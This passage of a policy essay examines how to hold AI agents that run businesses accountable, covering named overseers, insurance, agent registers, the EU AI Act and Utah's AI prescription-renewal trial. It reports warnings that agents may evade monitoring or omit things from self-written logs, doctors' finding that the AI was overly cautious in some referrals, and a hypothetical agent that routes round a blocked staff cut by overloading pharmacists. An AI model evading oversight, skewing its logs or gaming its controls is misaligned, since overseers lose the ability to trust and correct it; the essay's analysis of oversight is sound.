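Reed and colleagues want reviewers to have live access to logs, test results and technical documentation, and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They accept that only software could read so much material in time. Software built on the agent's own model may overlook the same problems as the agent, so the named person also needs figures from other sources, such as a fridge thermometer or the till. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may lead agents to find ways round monitoring that obstructs their goals. The systems the agent uses should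 produce the log, because an agent that writes its own log could leave things out.

The duty to resign puts little pressure on the owner unless the business must close while the post is vacant. Suppose a shop earns 2,000 a day before rent and wages, and needs 30 days to replace a named person who has resigned in protest. If the shop can keep trading, the resignation costs the owner little more than a job advert. If it must close, the owner loses 60,000, and so has a strong reason to listen to the person's objections before they resign.

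A dishonest holder of the post could use the threat of closure to demand a pay rise, and closing a pharmacy or care home harms the people who rely on it. For essential services it would be better to suspend only the agent, which would lose its access as soon as the post fell vacant. Human staff would then run the business until the regulator accepted a replacement.

### Making the owner or an insurer pay

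Giving the named human more power does not help a customer whose claim exceeds the business's assets. Delaware's draft law would require the sole member of an AI-managed company to keep it adequately funded. A legislature could go further and make the owner personally liable for anything the company cannot pay. Owners would then think harder before telling an agent to make as much money as possible. But small investors might stay away, since limited liability exists to protect them from such losses. Other owners would avoid that liability by holding the business through a second company with no money.

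Compulsory insurance, which Germany already has for driverless vehicles, avoids some of this. A similar rule for AI-run shops could also improve safety. Suppose a shop without good controls on its agent causes one claim of 400,000 every 50 years on average, and a shop with them causes one every 200 years. The insurer's expected cost is 8,000 a year for the first shop and 2,000 for the second, so an insurer that can verify the controls can offer the careful owner a much lower premium.

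Insurers would currently find both figures hard to estimate, because AI-run businesses have almost no claims history and an owner can change the model during a policy. Many shops may also use the same model, so one fault could produce hundreds of claims in a week. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurance law were badly drafted, an owner could comply by buying a cheap policy that excludes everything the agent does.

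Insurance would still not tell anyone why the agent had bought a cold plate instead of a fridge.

### Bringing in the companies that supply the AI

Neither the owner nor the named human can correct a fault inside the model. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulators to have power over the developer and the companies that adapt its model, while the regulated business keeps the main responsibility. Their recommendation goes against the interests of Microsoft, a large supplier of AI that funded their research.

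The milder option works through contracts. The FCA requires financial firms to obtain certain promises from companies that run their computer systems, including access to data and premises for the firm, its auditors and the regulator. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, because unwanted autonomous actions are hard to predict. A large bank could insist anyway, but a café would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Even if the supplier agreed to share information, it could define that information so narrowly that the café learned nothing useful.

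Regulators could also supervise suppliers directly. A British regime introduced in 2025 lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated suppliers must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope with particular emergencies and undergo an annual review. Reed and colleagues expected the major AI providers to be candidates for designation.

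This would help if a model that many banks use broke down. It would do much less for a pharmacy whose agent cuts staff too far, because the model would be working normally. Most of the large suppliers are foreign, so their governments may object. A company with customers in 50 countries could face 50 sets of rules. Regulators may not have enough experts to understand what the suppliers report. Reed and colleagues suggest making the suppliers do more of the analysis, but then the regulator would depend on the companies it was supposed to check.

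### Registering the agent

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties every AI agent to at least one identified legal person. Each agent would carry machine-readable rules, and as it acts, software would check its actions against those rules and the law in force. The paper also describes a "legal kill switch" for revoking an agent's authority.

A register of this kind could exclude any agent that nobody will answer for. It could also let an agent's authority lapse when its owner dies or its company dissolves, which would deal with the agent that keeps trading for years after its owner's death. Blycha and colleagues add that registration would help with insurance. They think strict liability could discourage businesses from using agents at all unless there is a practical way to trace the risk and insure it.

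Somebody would have to build and run the register, and other businesses would have to check it. Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents, because otherwise an owner could choose not to register. Even then, an unregistered agent could fill in an ordinary web form as if it were a person. The architecture is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions.

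For a regulated trade, the main weakness is that a legal person can be a company, so an inspector who looked up an agent might find one of two LLCs that own each other. A pharmacy board would have to require every entry to lead to a human.

### Holding the AI itself accountable

Leibo and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the AI has no owner to find. They argue that a society can give an AI some parts of personhood without the rest, for example by making it subject to sanctions without giving it a vote. They propose letting courts seize an agent's money or software, which would require the agent to have a stable address, through a public register or a cryptographic identity. Their framework could use the same register as Blycha and colleagues', but the register would have to keep working when an agent has no human owner.

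The disagreement is about what a sanction is for. Seizing an agent's money can compensate a victim whether or not the agent cares about losing it. It deters the next offence only if the agent changes its behaviour to protect its money, and nobody has shown that agents do this reliably. In maritime law, which Leibo and colleagues take as their model, the threat of losing a ship makes its owner more careful, but this kind of deterrence is unavailable when an agent has no owner.

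Direct accountability for AI agents would also be easy to abuse if it replaced the owner's liability. An owner could give an agent $300, collect the profits every night and offer the agent as the defendant when something went wrong. Direct accountability therefore makes sense as a last resort against agents that really have no owner. It would add little in a pharmacy, because the regulator can already pursue somebody under the licence.

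### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act already requires some businesses to have a human overseer, mainly when they use AI in ways it classifies as high-risk. A business using a high-risk system (a "deployer") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, use suitable data, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the business has reason to think the system may be dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Reed and colleagues read the duty to suspend as absolute, but most of the other duties as duties to take care.

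Developers have a matching duty to design high-risk systems so that the overseer can override a result or stop the system. This ability is close to the stop power in the table, although the Act lets the business decide who holds it.

Most of what Mona does falls outside these duties. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, marking exams and certain decisions about workers, but not ordering eggs, pricing cinnamon buns or choosing a cold plate. It does cover software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so Mona's choice of baristas would probably count. A rota based only on when people are free would probably not count, but one that gave fewer shifts to slower workers would. A café could therefore need a human overseer to protect job applicants but not the customers who eat its food.

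A café that uses a general-purpose model to choose its staff may take on the developer's heavier duties, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. Small businesses are unlikely to know this.

The original Act applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Even then, a private business will not have to give the authorities the overseer's name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but they fall on the business. The Act therefore requires the overseer to be qualified and to have some power, but does not require the overseer to be publicly identified or to risk a personal sanction.

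### The case for doing without the human

Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". One argument for this view is that a business that waits for a person to approve each order will lose to a competitor that doesn't, so owners will keep reducing the person's role until only the title is left. The experiments on human review also partly support the view, since people often approve an AI's mistakes and may make a good system worse.

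However, those experiments did not test powers such as a minimum staffing level or an off switch. The law can also remove much of the commercial pressure by imposing the same cost on every competitor. Every American pharmacy has to pay a pharmacist, so no pharmacy gains an advantage by doing without one. Andon Labs itself had people review Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker.

The better argument for removing the human is that some people get no service when the law requires a scarce professional. Utah has acted on this argument by partly waiving the rule that only licensed humans may renew a prescription.

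### How Utah's trial works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement lasts twelve months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The service opened in January 2026.

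A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in the patient's health. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

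The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban, but no controlled drugs. It cannot start a treatment or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Doctronic must log every decision and report to the state monthly, and the state can end the trial at any time.

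Human review decreases over three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

Under the agreement, the state also will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with the patient or another health professional. In most regulated trades such a person would be an unlawful nominal holder, but Utah has made the role legal, so being named on the prescription no longer puts the clinician's licence at risk.

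Patients keep their legal right to sue Doctronic, because the agreement does not waive any remedy for people whom its AI harms.

### What the trial has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months, all in the phase when doctors checked every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, the share that at least one doctor considered appropriate rose to 97 per cent. The AI declined to renew the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors considered it overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them.

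Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and they could see only what the AI had collected. If the AI had not asked about dizziness, the reviewer might have approved the renewal without knowing that the patient had fallen twice. Yesil (2026) also points out, in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, that agreement between the AI and doctors does not show that patients avoid harm. The state has since begun an independent review.

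The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, records no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

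The absence of serious incidents is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase had suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). If the next 1,000 patients also avoided serious harm, that limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent.

The final phase would provide much less protection. At the early rate, the AI would approve about 720 of every 1,000 requests, and about 22 of those approvals would have satisfied neither doctor. A random check of 5 to 10 per cent would include only one or two of the 22. Most of these approvals might be harmless, since the doctors had asked for more information and had not necessarily found a danger. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has also said that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it did, the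 results so far would be a less reliable guide to the system's performance.

### The dispute with Utah's doctors

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial at once. They had learned of the trial only after it began, and they argued that each renewal calls for a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that a doctor still approved every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board and the department have since set up a joint working group.

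The board was right to object to being left out, but it assumes that doctors carefully reassess patients before every prescription renewal. Doctronic claims in its proposal that doctors often renew without speaking to the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be an improvement, and a fair trial would compare the AI with what doctors actually do. Nearly all of Utah's counties also have areas with too few primary care doctors. Reed and colleagues accept that society might reasonably tolerate a medical AI slightly worse than a specialist if it greatly shortened the wait.

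Other waivers may follow. Two more companies, August AI and Nolla Health, are joining Utah's programme, and Yesil reports that they plan to cover chronic disease refills and first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

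Gradually reducing review, as Utah does, is a good way to test an AI that performs one narrow task. It is less useful for an agent that manages a whole business, because doctors can judge a prescription renewal on its own, but the harm from a staffing decision may not appear until weeks later, when someone else makes a mistake.

### A design for an AI-managed pharmacy

Suppose a US state lets an AI agent control a pharmacy's ordering, staff schedule, opening hours and budget, while pharmacists still review and check every prescription. The state pharmacy board could license the pharmacy only if it adopted the following arrangement.

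The owner names a pharmacist-in-charge, who proves their identity and accepts the post directly with the board. The owner also names a human director who is responsible for the goals given to the agent. Both names go on a public register, along with the model that runs the shop. If the model changes, the owner must file a new notice, and a human manager must approve the new model's main decisions for a month.

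Before starting the job, the pharmacist spends a day with the agent in a simulated shop where the board has planted errors, such as a missing delivery of insulin. A pharmacist who misses the serious errors needs more training or better information on the screen. Pharmacists repeat the test every year.

Separate software, which the agent cannot change, blocks certain actions until the pharmacist approves them. These include cutting staff below a minimum, changing a supplier, altering which safety warnings appear and writing to a public authority. The software also sends a copy of the log to a server outside the owner's control. A switch removes the agent's access to the bank, email, rota and ordering systems, and a human deputy who knows how to do those jobs takes over. The staff practise this once a month.

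If the owner has not dealt with a serious danger within 24 hours, the pharmacist must report it to the board. The owner cannot dismiss the pharmacist without giving the board reasons. If the pharmacist's post falls vacant, the agent loses its access that day, but the pharmacy can stay open under an interim pharmacist and the deputy.

| Element | What the design requires | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
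| Identity | A verified pharmacist and a verified director on a public register | Either could still be lending a name |
| Qualification | A pharmacist's licence and a yearly test with planted errors | A simulation may leave out the error that matters |
| Presence | One post per person and at least 20 hours a week on site, with another pharmacist on duty at other times | Problems can develop between shifts |
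| Power to stop the activity | Approval of listed actions, a working switch and a deputy | The owner may discourage its use |
| Personal sanction | Loss of licence for false statements, skipped tests or ignored alerts; a ban for a director who obstructs the pharmacist | The board has to investigate |

The company would be strictly liable for the harm its agent causes and would have to insure against it. The pharmacist would not be punished for an error the required checks could not have revealed.

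The pharmacist's extra work looks manageable. If the agent makes 300 decisions a day and the software sends ten to the pharmacist, reviewing them takes half an hour at three minutes each. Five random checks add 15 minutes. That comes to four and a half hours over a six-day week, or about $15,000 a year at $65 an hour. The deputy, the insurance and the separate software would cost more, and a small pharmacy might find it cheaper to keep its human manager.

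Suppose the owner tells the agent to raise profits. It tries to remove a technician from Saturdays, but the rota software blocks the change. It then advertises a discount that brings in 100 more prescriptions a day. No listed rule forbids this, but the pharmacists now have less time for each prescription. Someone who works in the shop will notice by lunchtime, and can end the discount and add an hourly prescription limit to the software.

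The pharmacist would be less likely to notice if the usual courier began leaving insulin in a warm van to save fuel. The agent would not have changed the supplier, so the software would not have sent an approval request. To catch the problem, somebody would have to put a thermometer in the van and send its readings straight to the pharmacist.
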